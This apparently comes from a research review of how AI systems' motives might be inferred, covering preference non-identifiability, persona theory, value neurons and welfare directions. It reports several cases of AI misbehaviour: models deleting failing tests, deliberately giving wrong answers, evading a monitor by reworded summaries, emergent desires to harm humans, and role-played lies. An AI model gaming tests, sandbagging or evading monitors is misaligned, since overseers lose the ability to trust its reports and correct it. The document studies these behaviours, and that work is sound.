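So far we have assumed that the robot always does the best it can for its reward. Without that assumption, the ambiguity is much worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into a policy. They prove that even someone who knew a person's policy perfectly could not work out both parts from it, because for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy.

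Consider a robot that always chooses charging over mapping when its battery is low. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward for charging | Reward for mapping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | charging |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | charging |
| Indifferent: follows a fixed list of reflexes | 0 | 0 | charging |

Watching the robot for longer would not help, because the three explanations can match in every situation.

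Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation of their data, but that preference can't rule out the absurd explanations here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The anti-rational explanation is almost as short as the rational one because it needs only a couple of extra minus signs. Every explanation has to contain enough information to produce the policy, so none can be much shorter than the indifferent explanation, which consists of the policy and a reward of zero.

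A preference for simple explanations may even favour implausible ones, because a sensible explanation of human behaviour has to include a lot of detail about mistakes. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, digits from people's own social security numbers changed how much they would pay for various goods. A sensible explanation would have to separate the buyers' tastes from the effect of the digits, and specify why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A program could reproduce every price without any of this. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that simplicity favours the implausible explanations. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is a single character. But the near-tie in simplicity between a reward and its opposite doesn't depend on the conjecture.

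Even if several explanations of a system's motives predict the same behaviour, it matters which one is right, because people use motives for more than prediction. For example, if engineers improve the anti-rational robot by giving it a planner that maximizes its reward, it will avoid its charger until the battery dies. In physics, by contrast, two theories that always agree in their predictions are interchangeable in practice, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out.

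People constantly judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these normative assumptions, because observation alone can't supply them. The assumptions differ even among humans. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study which found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviours in systematically different ways. It is even less clear which assumptions would suit a language model.

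### What access to the internals adds

The proof assumes an observer who knows the whole policy but can't see the mechanism that produces it. An engineer who can change the stored rewards could quickly tell the three robots apart. If the engineer added 2 to the reward for charging, the rational robot would still charge, but the anti-rational robot would switch to mapping because charging would no longer have the lowest reward. The indifferent robot would charge whatever the rewards were.

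The test also shows that the rational and anti-rational robots differ mainly in their labels. A robot that picks the lowest "reward" works exactly like one that minimizes a cost. LeCun's proposed agent, for example, minimizes a number that represents discomfort. An engineer who knows how the planner uses the number won't misread it because of its name.

Access to the internals therefore largely solves the problem in designs that store the reward separately, but a trained network may have no boundary between reward and planner. The mapping robot with a learned policy headed for any charger in view, even when its battery was nearly full. It might have been attracted to chargers and planned well, or it might have had the goal of keeping its battery charged and planned badly. An inspector could trace every connection from the camera to the wheels, and both descriptions would still fit. The tracing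 would help the inspector predict when the robot will head for a charger, but engineers who want to improve the robot still wouldn't know whether to preserve this habit or correct it.

In the worst case, inspecting a model's internals would reveal nothing. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a hypothetical language model that is just an enormous table of stored responses. Some responses might look like strategic lies, but training a probe on some of the entries would not help it predict the others. Nobody could build such a table, because storing every possible response of even GPT-3 (2020) would take far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. A real network has to reuse the same computations for many responses, so an inspector has something to find. Gemma's preference direction is a plausible example,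 since it shifts choices between many kinds of task.

### Motivation as a summary of behaviour

A shared computation may still not count as a motive. Murayama and Jach (2025) raise this problem for humans in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*. Their main example is the need for competence, which is also one of the needs CompanionAgent tracks. Monkeys work on puzzles, people spend years learning, and both explore without an obvious reward. Psychologists often explain all of this behavior by a basic need to master one's environment.

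Murayama and Jach object that this explanation names a cause without saying what it is or how it produces the behaviour. It is a little like explaining a person's actions by a smaller person inside who wants to do them, since the smaller person's motivation would need explaining too. They still consider the concept useful, because the need for competence ties together many observations and predicts behaviour that nobody had observed when psychologists proposed it. But they think that many separate mental processes produce the behaviour, and that people notice the regularities and call them motivation. Similarly, a car's reliability is real and predicts how often it will break down, but it isn't a part that a mechanic can remove and examine.

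If researchers don't know what a need consists of, they can't tell which related states are part of it. Suppose they want to know whether satisfying students' need for competence improves their mathematics results. They may want to hold self-esteem constant, which makes sense if it is separate from the need, but if it is part of the need, this removes some of what they are trying to measure. An engineer who steers a model along a "competence" direction would have the same difficulty telling whether the model's need had changed or only its confidence.

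Smith and colleagues use a chess program to illustrate how a machine's behaviour can show a regularity without a shared cause. A program that picks moves by searching ahead might often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside so that another can attack. An opponent could learn to expect this, yet the program might contain nothing that represents a discovered attack. The search could have picked each one simply because it was the best move in that position. They don't think language models work in quite this way, but the example shows that someone can predict a system's behaviour from an apparent tendency that isn't stored anywhere inside it.

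The critique is weaker for simple drives. Researchers once tied hunger directly to a lack of food, and a robot's battery deficit is at least as concrete. The critique also doesn't show that designers can't build a motivational layer. If someone built CompanionAgent, its need for competence would be a number in a formula and would influence the agent's behaviour whether or not humans have anything similar. The name "need for competence" might still mislead people into expecting humanlike behaviour from the agent.

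The critique could be tested on trained models. If exploring, solving puzzles and persisting at hard tasks all depend on one internal quantity, removing it should weaken all three. If they come from separate processes, removing any one process should leave some of the behaviour intact. Zhou and Ackerman found that models wrote no better for outcomes they preferred. This gives some support to the second possibility, because it suggests that a model can choose an outcome without trying harder for it.

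In *It's bigger on the inside*, a reply to Murayama and Jach, Del Giudice (2025) defends motivational concepts but agrees that psychologists should replace opaque constructs with explicit mechanisms. Del Giudice argues that the theory of motivational systems has already begun to do this, with an evolutionary account in which emotions set goals and so connect the energy behind an action to its direction. If this is right, some human motives are real mechanisms that researchers can map. Language models don't share this evolutionary history, so a map of human motives would at most suggest what to look for in a model.

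Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2026) would make the concepts precise by turning them into computational models. They examined the main texts of self-determination theory, the theory of motivation that Ryan and Deci developed, and found that "competence" covers at least three things. Effectance is seeing that one's actions have effects, including unintended ones. Task performance is doing well at something one set out to do. Capacity growth is gaining new skills or improving old ones. A person writing about competence can leave the choice open, but a programmer has to pick a formula. With invented numbers, a robot's scores might look like this:

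| What the robot does | Effectance | Task performance | Capacity growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a familiar door every time, as it did last week | low | 1.0 | 0 |
| Opens a difficult lock in 30% of attempts, up from 10% last week | medium | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Knocks a bell off a shelf by accident and hears it ring | high | no task | 0 |

Three robots could display the same label, "need for competence", and behave differently. One that maximized task performance would keep opening the familiar door, and one that maximized capacity growth would practise on the lock. One that sought effectance would look for new things to knock over, because the psychologist Robert White, who introduced the idea, thought that interest fades once a situation offers nothing new.

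The ambiguity also affects how psychologists measure competence. In the standard questionnaires that Deterding and colleagues examined, most questions are about task performance. Only one is about learning new skills, and none covers effectance in the sense of seeing one's actions have effects.

Murayama and Jach want an account of mental processes to replace the existing theory as the explanation. Deterding and colleagues want computational models to complement that theory, and they recommend starting from AI research on competence-based intrinsic motivation, which already has suitable formulas. Such a formula would help someone inspecting a designed system, because it defines what "competence" means there. It would help less with a trained network, because it might predict the network's behaviour very well even if the network computes something else.

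### Motives that belong to a character

Even if a language model contains something that works like a motive, the motive may not belong to the model as a whole. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, argues that talking to an AI assistant is much like talking to a character in a story the model is writing.

The argument starts from how companies train language models. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Suppose that in one story, a former colleague asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To predict what David will do, the model needs some representation of what he wants. In this way, it learns to simulate a huge range of characters. Further training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product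 behaves.

A reader can predict what a character like David will do from his desires without thinking that the author shares them. Similarly, an inspector might read the Assistant's motives correctly but learn little about what the same network would do in another role. Gilg and colleagues' probe carried over only partly from one persona to another. They also found that the Assistant seems to be Gemma's default persona. On a sample of 200 tasks, the preferences they measured without a persona prompt correlated at 0.975 with those they measured after telling the model it was a helpful assistant.

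Marks and colleagues' most striking evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour much more broadly. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. Afterwards it also expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world.

Marks and colleagues explain this by treating each training example as evidence about the Assistant's character. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly such evidence could add up. Suppose the model starts with a 99% chance that the Assistant is conscientious and a 1% chance that it is malicious. A conscientious programmer inserts a security flaw unasked 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one example of such code, the chance that the Assistant is malicious is

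(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 34%

After a second example, the probability is about 96%. A malicious character would want to do other harmful things too, so the change would also show up in tasks unrelated to programming. Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to say that training only updates such probabilities, but they find the comparison useful.

This explanation predicts that the broad misalignment should not appear if the user explicitly asks for insecure code, because a helpful programmer would also write it, so doing so is no longer a sign of malice. When researchers trained models on the same insecure code but added such requests to the prompts, the broad misalignment did not appear. The code alone can't easily explain this result, since it was the same in both cases.

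A study of OpenAI's GPT-4o found that an internal feature, which the researchers named "toxic persona", strongly controls emergent misalignment. Strengthening the feature increased the misaligned behaviour, and suppressing it had the opposite effect. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pre-training documents. So the training that caused the misalignment seems to have drawn on a type of character the model already represented.

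Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, which inspectors can look for by name. But they warn that the evidence may be biased, because representations carried over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, researchers would find mostly the familiar traits and miss whatever else the model had learned.

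What a model writes about its own motives is less dependable. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its "secret goal", the model completed the sentence by giving the goal as making paperclips. Making paperclips is a stock example in discussions of AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in the model's later training encouraged this goal. The model probably supplied the sort of secret that an AI in a story would have.

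Giving a model a different persona doesn't always change its goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared how models and people choose their own goals while learning. Telling the models to act as human participants had little effect, and the effect varied between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro became less repetitive than people and cycled through its goals more consistently. This is some evidence that a model doesn't simply take on the motives of whatever character a prompt describes. But the models may have failed to imitate people because they didn't know how people behave in such a task.

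### Motives outside every character

An inspector who understood the Assistant perfectly could predict everything the system does only if nothing else in the system pursued goals. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether anything else does, and they describe a range of views. On the "operating system" view, the network only runs the simulation, and any goals belong to the characters. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. On the "router" view, a simple mechanism chooses which character to enact, and its choices can serve a purpose that no character has.

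They illustrate the router view with a model that can enact Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Engineers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to enact an Alice who lies, or it could enact Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob honestly doesn't know the answer, so in the second case an inspector who examined both characters would find no intention to deceive. The deception would come from the rule for switching between them.

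Some results suggest that the Assistant's preferences do affect text outside its own replies. In one experiment, a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip would decide its task, with heads for a probability problem and tails for a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The text broke off just before the user announced the result. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the experiment, it systematically favoured the result that led to the preferred task, while the version from before the Assistant training typically put the odds near 50–50.

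These were the user's words, so the Assistant's character can't directly explain them. The network might have acquired the Assistant's preferences itself, or learned to expect events to turn out as the Assistant would like. The Assistant's traits might also leak into the other characters the network simulates. The experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

Other results count against a strong version of the shoggoth view. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued with what looked like the rest of a programming file. In general, the researchers see no more sign of coherent goals in such text than in the output of models that have only been pre-trained.

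This could change as companies do more reinforcement learning, which can produce goal-directed behaviour in networks that have never simulated a character. Chess programs have reached superhuman play this way without any human games to imitate. Marks and colleagues did not find that their theory became less accurate during 2025, when companies greatly expanded this training, but they think it could. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that persona theory is already an incomplete account of how AI systems behave.

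### Telling a goal from a habit

People usually have a good idea of what an animal wants. If a dog that likes food walks past a closed cupboard with food inside, it probably doesn't know the food is there. Smith and colleagues describe this as a triangle of desires, beliefs and actions, where knowing two helps people work out the third. Observers are often unsure of both a language model's desires and its beliefs, so a single action can fit many combinations of the two. Suppose a coding model deletes a test that its program fails. Its goal may have been to write correct code, and it represented the test as faulty, or its goal may have been only to appear to succeed, and it represented the test as sound.

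A model's beliefs are hard to establish because they change easily with the prompt. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro plays an agent guarding secret documents, and the prompt implies that there has been a security breach. When the President asks about it, the model insists that everything is secure and describes its own rigid posture, as a novelist might. If the model is treating the exchange as fiction, it may have no goal of deceiving anyone, even though an honesty benchmark would label its answer a lie. When told to stop roleplaying, it almost always identifies itself as Gemini again.

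The same instruction gives a different result when the original prompt tells Gemini that it is Qwen, a model from another company. Under normal questioning, Gemini usually keeps saying it is Qwen. Smith and colleagues think this prompt may have changed what the model believes about itself, in which case it isn't lying either. An observer who saw only the two false statements couldn't tell that they probably have different causes.

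Conversation also gives observers little to check a model's statements against. If a person claims not to know where the keys are and then walks straight to them, the action exposes the lie. When a chatbot contradicts itself, observers have only two statements and may not be able to tell which one reflects its beliefs. Smith and colleagues therefore see more promise in studying agents that act, such as coding systems, though they note that behaviour in realistic settings can have many explanations besides deception. They still expect that researchers can in principle identify strategic deception in AI systems, as they have in some animals.

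The best evidence comes from changing what the system believes and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match. A dog that whines at the door to be let out to play may be trying to make its owner think it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If the dog keeps whining when its owner clearly doesn't believe it needs the toilet, habit is the more likely explanation.

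Smith and colleagues discuss a similar case in which researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have been planning to get around the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of harsh wording without representing the monitor at all. Researchers could investigate by telling the model that nobody is monitoring the summaries any more. If it began to mention nationality openly, that would suggest it had been taking the monitor into account. If its summaries stayed the same, a habit would be more likely, although the model might not have believed what it was told.

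## Whether a value signal measures what a system wants

Even if a trained model contains a signal that engineers can read and use to change its choices, that signal may not show what the system wants. It might only forecast success, register good news, or respond to texts about fairness, and a system can do any of these without wanting success, good news or fairness. Researchers have nonetheless given such signals names like "value", "dopamine" and "welfare", which all suggest that they show what the system wants.

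Psychologists have a similar problem with exams. A mathematics exam full of long word problems may partly measure reading speed. If so, it has poor construct validity, because its scores depend on something other than mathematical ability. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies four checks from psychological testing to directions in language models.

### Four checks on a name

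Imagine that researchers find a signal in a rat's brain and call it hunger. The four checks would work like this:

| Check | What it requires | The "hunger" signal passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent | Different routes to the same thing give the same reading | it rises after a missed meal and after a long run |
| Discriminant | Things that should not matter leave the reading alone | it stays the same when the rat is thirsty or frightened |
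| Nomological | The reading relates to other quantities as the theory predicts | it grows with the hours since the last meal and predicts how much the rat will eat |
| Causal | Normal behaviour depends on the signal | the hungry rat eats less when researchers silence it |

"Nomological" refers to the lawlike relations that a theory predicts.

A mislabeled signal can pass several of these checks. Suppose the rat's signal actually tracks stress. Missed meals and long runs are both stressful, so the signal passes the convergent check, and it may well grow with the hours since the last meal. The mistake shows up only when someone frightens a well-fed rat and the signal rises.

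Agreement between several measures of what a system wants is weaker evidence than it looks, because something else might shift them all. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety optimised inputs, which they call "euphorics", to be as attractive as possible to a model choosing between options. The inputs also shifted the model's reports about itself and the tone of its replies. The researchers take this as evidence that choices, self-reports and tone all reflect one underlying thing. That thing could be something like wellbeing, but a cheerful context might also shift all three. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need inputs that sound cheerful but lead to results the model usually avoids.

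### Neurons that forecast a correct answer

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for a signal that tracks how well a model's work on a problem is going. They borrowed the definition of value from reinforcement learning:

V(s) = expected value of r, given s

Here s is the problem plus what the model has written so far, and r is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If the model would finish a half-written solution correctly in 7 attempts out of 10, the value at that point is 0.7.

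To find this quantity inside a model, they trained a probe on the activations at one layer while the model solved problems. Only the final answer earns a reward, so for most of a solution there is no correct value to train on. They got around this by comparing each forecast with the next one:

- During the solution, error = γ × (current forecast) − (previous forecast)
- At the end, error = r − (last forecast)

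The discount γ is so close to 1 that it hardly matters. Suppose the forecast is 0.6 after one token and 0.7 after the next. The error is about 0.1, so training raises the earlier forecast towards the later one. If the last forecast is 0.9 and the answer is correct, the final error is also 0.1. Training repeatedly reduces the squares of these errors, which passes information about the result from the end of the solution back to the beginning.

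Xu and colleagues then tested how many of the activations the probe needed. They call each position in the list of activations a neuron. They added up the sizes of the weights connecting each neuron to the probe and removed the neurons with the smallest totals. The probe's forecasts were nearly as good with only about 1% of the neurons, which they named "value neurons".

Each set of forecasts was scored by how often a problem the model went on to solve received a higher forecast than one it got wrong, so guessing would give 0.5. Before the model had written anything, value neurons scored 0.67 on average across four models and two sets of problems. The model's stated confidence scored 0.52. On another set of mathematics problems, value neurons mostly scored above 0.8 at the end of a solution.

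Question length, however, scored 0.62 without any access to the model's internals. For the smallest of the four models, it did better than the value neurons on both sets of problems. The comparison may also favor the value neurons, because Xu and colleagues used whichever level of pruning worked best. The early forecasts may therefore depend partly on how hard a question looks. They can still be called forecasts, since a good forecast of success should take difficulty into account.

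Value signals are forecasts, which is a serious objection to treating them as desires. A weather forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain need not want rain, and a student who expects to fail an exam may badly want to pass. DeepSeek R1 gave wrong answers on purpose when its instructions seemed to ask for a low score. An accurate estimate of its chance of answering correctly would have been close to 0, even though the model was doing what it intended.

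The researchers also chose the standard of success when they trained the probe to predict correct answers. If they had trained it to predict long answers, and the activations contained that information, they would have found "length neurons", but this would not show that the model wanted to write at length.

Xu and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between the forecast and the model's behaviour might help reveal models that act differently when tested. Nobody has tested this idea. Value is defined as the chance that this model, behaving as it does, will answer correctly, so a perfect forecast would already account for a deliberate mistake and there would be no mismatch. The method could work only if the probe detected the model's ability but not its intention to fail.

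### What happens without the value neurons

The most striking evidence that these neurons matter comes from disabling them. Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning, then tested the altered model on MATH500, a benchmark of competition math problems. The intact model solved 75.2% of them.

| Layer | Without value neurons | Without random neurons | Without neurons that predict the next token |
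|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% |

The neurons in the last column were found with the same kind of probe, trained to predict the next token instead of the reward.

When Xu and colleagues removed the value neurons in layer 2, the model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems dropped from 93.0% to 52.8%. Factual recall hardly changed, with accuracy rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one set of questions and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. If the model had simply stopped working, it should have failed at factual recall too.

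Layer 2 is a lenient test because removal did less damage there than in any of the other three layers. These results don't show whether factual recall would survive removal in layer 5, where mathematics collapsed completely. Long solutions are also more fragile than short answers. If general damage made each step of reasoning 95% reliable, the model would still answer 95% of one-step questions but complete only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of twenty-step solutions. So damage unrelated to reward could hurt mathematics and mostly spare recall.

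A few neurons in language models take extremely large values on almost every input, and deleting them can disrupt later processing regardless of what they represent. Xu and colleagues have not ruled out overlap with such neurons as an explanation for the effect of removing their value neurons. Some of their results count against this explanation. Removing other neurons known for their extreme values lowered accuracy on MATH500 by at most 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons in the same layer. However, a standard method for finding important neurons, which uses no information about reward, picked a set in layer 3 whose removal lowered accuracy by 27 points.

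They also leave open whether a probe trained on a fresh sample of the model's answers would select the same neurons. There is some reason to think it would. They compared the model with the version from before its reinforcement learning, and judging from their figures, about 44% of the top 1% of neurons were the same, when chance would give about 1%. They call the removal experiments preliminary and thank Nell Watson, who ran an independent replication with a preregistered plan, for improving their understanding of the results. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they describe the experiments as confirming that the neurons are specifically tied to reward.

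Even if further work ruled out every alternative, it would show only that the model needs these neurons to reason well. A model that tracks how its solution is going can abandon a bad approach, and it would solve fewer problems without that information. The forecast would therefore be useful, but it would not give the model a desire to solve the problems.

### Why "dopamine" is a misleading name

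Xu and colleagues named a second group "dopamine neurons" after brain cells that respond to unexpected rewards. The Transmitter describes the experiments that made these cells famous, in which monkeys saw a light and then received a little juice. At first, the cells fired when the juice arrived. After training, they fired at the light, and their activity dipped if no juice followed. The cells were responding to changes in the reward the monkey could expect.

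To look for something similar in a language model, Xu and colleagues split its solutions into paragraphs. At each break, they had the model finish the solution several times and counted how often it succeeded. If the success rate rises from 30% before a paragraph to 80% after it, the surprise for that paragraph is about +0.5. They trained a probe to predict these surprises from the activations, using only paragraphs where the change was larger than 0.3.

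In two worked examples, the activation of one neuron in layer 5 peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. The overall relationship was much weaker. The rank correlation between predicted and actual surprises averaged 0.28 across all layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, and including changes as small as 0.1 lowered it to 0.15.

The probe's readout is still useful for recognising progress towards a correct answer. At each paragraph break, Xu and colleagues let models write four continuations and kept the one with the highest predicted surprise. Three models solved an average of 72.3% of MATH500 this way, against 66.1% with continuations chosen at random. The experiment doesn't test for anything like craving, which people often associate with dopamine, and Xu and colleagues say they intend the name only as an analogy in computational role.

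### An axis for how things are going

A forecast of correct answers depends on a standard the researchers chose. A signal of how well things are going by the system's own standard would come closer to showing what it wants. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) present evidence for such a signal, which they call functional welfare. It is the model's estimate of how well or badly it is doing relative to its goals. They use "functional" to describe behaviour, without making any claim about experience.

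The definition of functional welfare is not yet settled. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* defines it as the dispositions and behaviours that express such an estimate. A reading from the activations could measure functional welfare under Han's definition, but under this one it would at most be evidence of it.

Han and colleagues wanted to see how reward affects a model when the task has no emotional content. The experiments on emergent misalignment could not settle this because insecure code is already associated with bad behaviour. Han and colleagues instead built a maze from some of the most neutral emoji. In the version Han describes in an online summary, also called *How's it going?*, the model is rewarded for reaching a ruler and punished for reaching a card index, while reaching a receipt brings neither reward nor punishment. At each step, the model moves north,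 south, east or west.

After training, they extracted one direction from moves that led to the reward and a nearly opposite one from moves that led to the punishment. The punishment direction promoted words about failure and impossibility and aligned with directions for negative emotions. When they steered models with it on tasks unrelated to the maze, the models gave gloomier reports about themselves, expressed more uncertainty, refused more requests and kept going back over their reasoning. The reward direction had the opposite effects.

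Without steering, a model's position on the axis moved towards the reward end when the model answered questions in mathematics and general knowledge correctly, and towards the punishment end when it answered wrongly. This held among answers that the model gave with similar confidence, so the axis reflects more than confidence.

The effects also appeared in models that had never seen the maze, and Han and colleagues conclude that training recruited an axis the model already had. Swapping which emoji earned the reward gave the same effects, so they don't come from a hidden association with rulers. The conference version, *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, adds that the results largely persist when models learn from examples of good moves instead of through reinforcement learning. Those models receive no reward, which weakens any claim that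 the axis is specific to reward. It may be part of how models learn any distinction between better and worse.

In terms of the four checks, this is a good deal of convergent evidence, since emotion words, self-reports, refusals and correct answers are all consistent with each other. But a direction for "this is working" or "this is going wrong" would probably be consistent with all of them too. Peiris similarly objected that the emotion directions in Claude may track situations like being stuck.

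Even a perfect reading of how well things are going for a model would not show what the model is trying to achieve. A spectator who doesn't know the rules of a game can still tell from the cheering that the home team is doing well. Similarly, an inspector who found the reading at the reward end of the axis would learn that events suit the model's goals, but not what those goals are. To find out, the inspector would have to vary the events one at a time and see which ones changed the reading.

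Han tried something like this with the maze. In a reply to a reader, Han explains that some of the questions about the models' sentiments were meant to reveal whether the models had come to like the rewarded emoji. The results were unclear. Han guesses that a trained model does not like the emoji outside the maze, although the team did not study this rigorously. If Han is right, the training changed what the model pursues in the maze without making it like rulers in general.

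### The same loss, with and without a warning

Li and colleagues designed their experiment to find out what such a direction measures. The model makes fifteen moves through a maze, an 11-by-11 grid described in text. Reaching an ice cream adds 15 points and reaching a cupcake subtracts 15. At a fixed moment, a wind carries the model onto one of the two. In half the runs, the model gets a message three steps earlier about where the wind will take it. In the other half, it gets no warning.

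No move can prevent the wind, so the warning changes only the information the model has. After the wind, the model receives its score change, either as a number such as −15 or as a sentence stating that the wind subtracted fifteen points. A model that was warned about the cupcake and one that was not have then lost the same number of points and have the same information about the loss. If the direction measures how good or bad the outcome was, its reading should be the same for both.

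To get a direction, Li and colleagues took the difference in means between a model's activations after good winds and after bad ones. They then measured how often the readout was higher after a good wind than after a bad one, where 0.5 is again guessing. To see how well a direction carries over to new conditions, they compared the scores above chance:

retained share = (new score − 0.5) / (original score − 0.5)

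Results from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, illustrate both tests. A direction fitted on numbers, in runs without a warning, scored 0.670 on numbers and 0.648 on sentences, so it kept 87% of its margin above 0.5 (0.148 / 0.170). A direction fitted on runs with a warning scored 0.830 on such runs but only 0.580 on runs without one, so it kept 24% of its margin (0.080 / 0.330).

| Model | Share retained from number to sentence | Share retained from warned to unwarned |
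|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 87% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87% | 30% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 161% | 34% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 97% | 55% |

Gemma's figure is above 100% because its direction worked better on sentences than on the numbers used to fit it. Directions fitted to sentences transferred less well to numbers, where Gemma's figure was only 37%. Overall, the directions do fairly well on the convergent check and badly on the discriminant one.

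Runs without a warning are harder to read in Qwen3-4B, where even a direction that Li and colleagues fitted on such runs scored only 0.670. In GPT-oss-20B, however, a direction fitted on unwarned runs scored 0.942, while the direction fitted on warned runs scored only 0.711 on the unwarned ones. The second direction did not capture most of the information in the unwarned runs, so the warning had changed where the model represents good and bad outcomes.

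Li and colleagues also edited the records of past runs. They exchanged the warnings between a run with a good wind and its twin with a bad wind, and changed nothing else. In one pair, the gap between the two readings just after the wind had been 16.51. With the warnings exchanged, it was −5.09, so the run that had ended on the cupcake now had the higher reading. When they instead exchanged the sentences that reported where the wind had taken the model, the gap hardly changed, falling to 14.92. Across all 300 mazes, exchanging only the warnings slightly reversed the average gap.

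This result is weaker evidence than the transfer test. In these runs the environment reported only the coordinates of the landing place, not the score. The warning was therefore the only sentence that mentioned the outcome, and a model that relied on it was using the best information it had.

The influence of a warning also does not prove that the direction is unrelated to feeling or value. People often take an expected loss differently from a sudden one, and the monkeys' dopamine cells responded differently to juice the monkeys had learned to expect. Li and colleagues accept that the direction may measure a state that includes expectations, and reject only the simpler claim that it measures how good or bad the actual outcome is.

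If a company used such a reading to monitor how its model was doing, the same setback would produce different readings depending on whether someone had told the model about it in advance. To compare two readings, the company would need a record of what the model had been told before each one.

### Does the reading behave like expected reward?

Li and colleagues next tested the relations that a theory of value predicts. If a direction tracks expected reward, its reading should grow as the reward gets closer. With a discount of 0.95 per step, 15 points count for about 12.9 three steps away and 14.3 one step away. In three of the four models, the gap between good and bad readings grew between the warning and the wind, and a discounted curve fitted it better than a constant. In the fourth model, Gemma, the gap shrank.

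A better test is whether the direction helps to predict how many points the model will still collect. The model's position, the number of moves left and other facts already predict some of this, so Li and colleagues measured how much the direction added. They set a minimum in advance of 10% of the total predictive power, and in all four models the direction accounted for less than 4%. The direction therefore distinguishes good news from bad, but before any maze training it contains almost no information about future reward, which is what "value" means in reinforcement learning.

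### Steering works, but removal does little

To test whether the direction affects behaviour, Li and colleagues measured how far a warning normally shifts the activations along it. They then added a shift of that size to Qwen3-4B in runs without a warning. This changed 3.8% of its moves, while shifts of the same size along eight random directions changed at most 1% each. A shift six times as large changed about half the moves, compared with 3–4% for random directions. By the usual standard for steering, the direction controls behaviour.

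However, a real warning has a far larger effect. A warning about the cupcake changed about 41% of the moves before the wind, and one about the ice cream changed about 24%. If warnings affected behaviour mainly through the direction, a shift of the natural size should have had an effect much larger than 3.8%.

The removal experiment supports the same conclusion. Qwen3-4B normally made a different move in 31.3% of cases depending on whether the warning was good or bad. When Li and colleagues removed the direction, this fell only slightly, to 30.3%. Removal changed 8.2% of individual moves, so it was strong enough to affect the model's behavior.

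The mapping robot shows how both results can be true, since its energy urge affected its movements only when no charger was in view. Qwen3-4B's behavior similarly changes when researchers intervene on the direction, but its ordinary response to a warning seems to rely on a different mechanism.

That conclusion is somewhat tentative. Li and colleagues removed the direction only at the point where the model was about to choose a move, and only in one layer or in three. The warning was still in the conversation, so later layers could have recovered the information from it. The result shows that the model doesn't need the direction at those places, though it may still use it.

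### After training on the maze

Han and colleagues studied models that had learned to seek rewards in a maze. There is no particular reason to expect a model without that training to value points, so Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with Han's released code and repeated every test. The reward and punishment directions in their trained model were almost exactly as opposed as Han had reported, which suggests that Li and colleagues had reproduced the effect.

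| Test on Qwen3-4B | Before maze training | After maze training |
|---|---|---|
| Share retained from number to sentence | 87% | 97% |
| Share retained from warned to unwarned | 24% | 40% |
| Contribution to predicting future points | 4% | 30% |
| Reduction in the warning's effect when they removed the direction from three layers | 2% | 19% |

The name "value" now fits the direction much better than it did. The direction contributes substantially to predicting future reward, and removing it changed the model's behaviour to some extent, while removing random directions in the same way did not. Training with reward can evidently turn a direction that the model barely used into one that partly guides its behaviour.

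Still, about four-fifths of the warning's effect remained after removal. The warning's total effect had also fallen to less than half its earlier size, because the trained model's moves had become more predictable, but the reading still depended heavily on whether a warning had come first.

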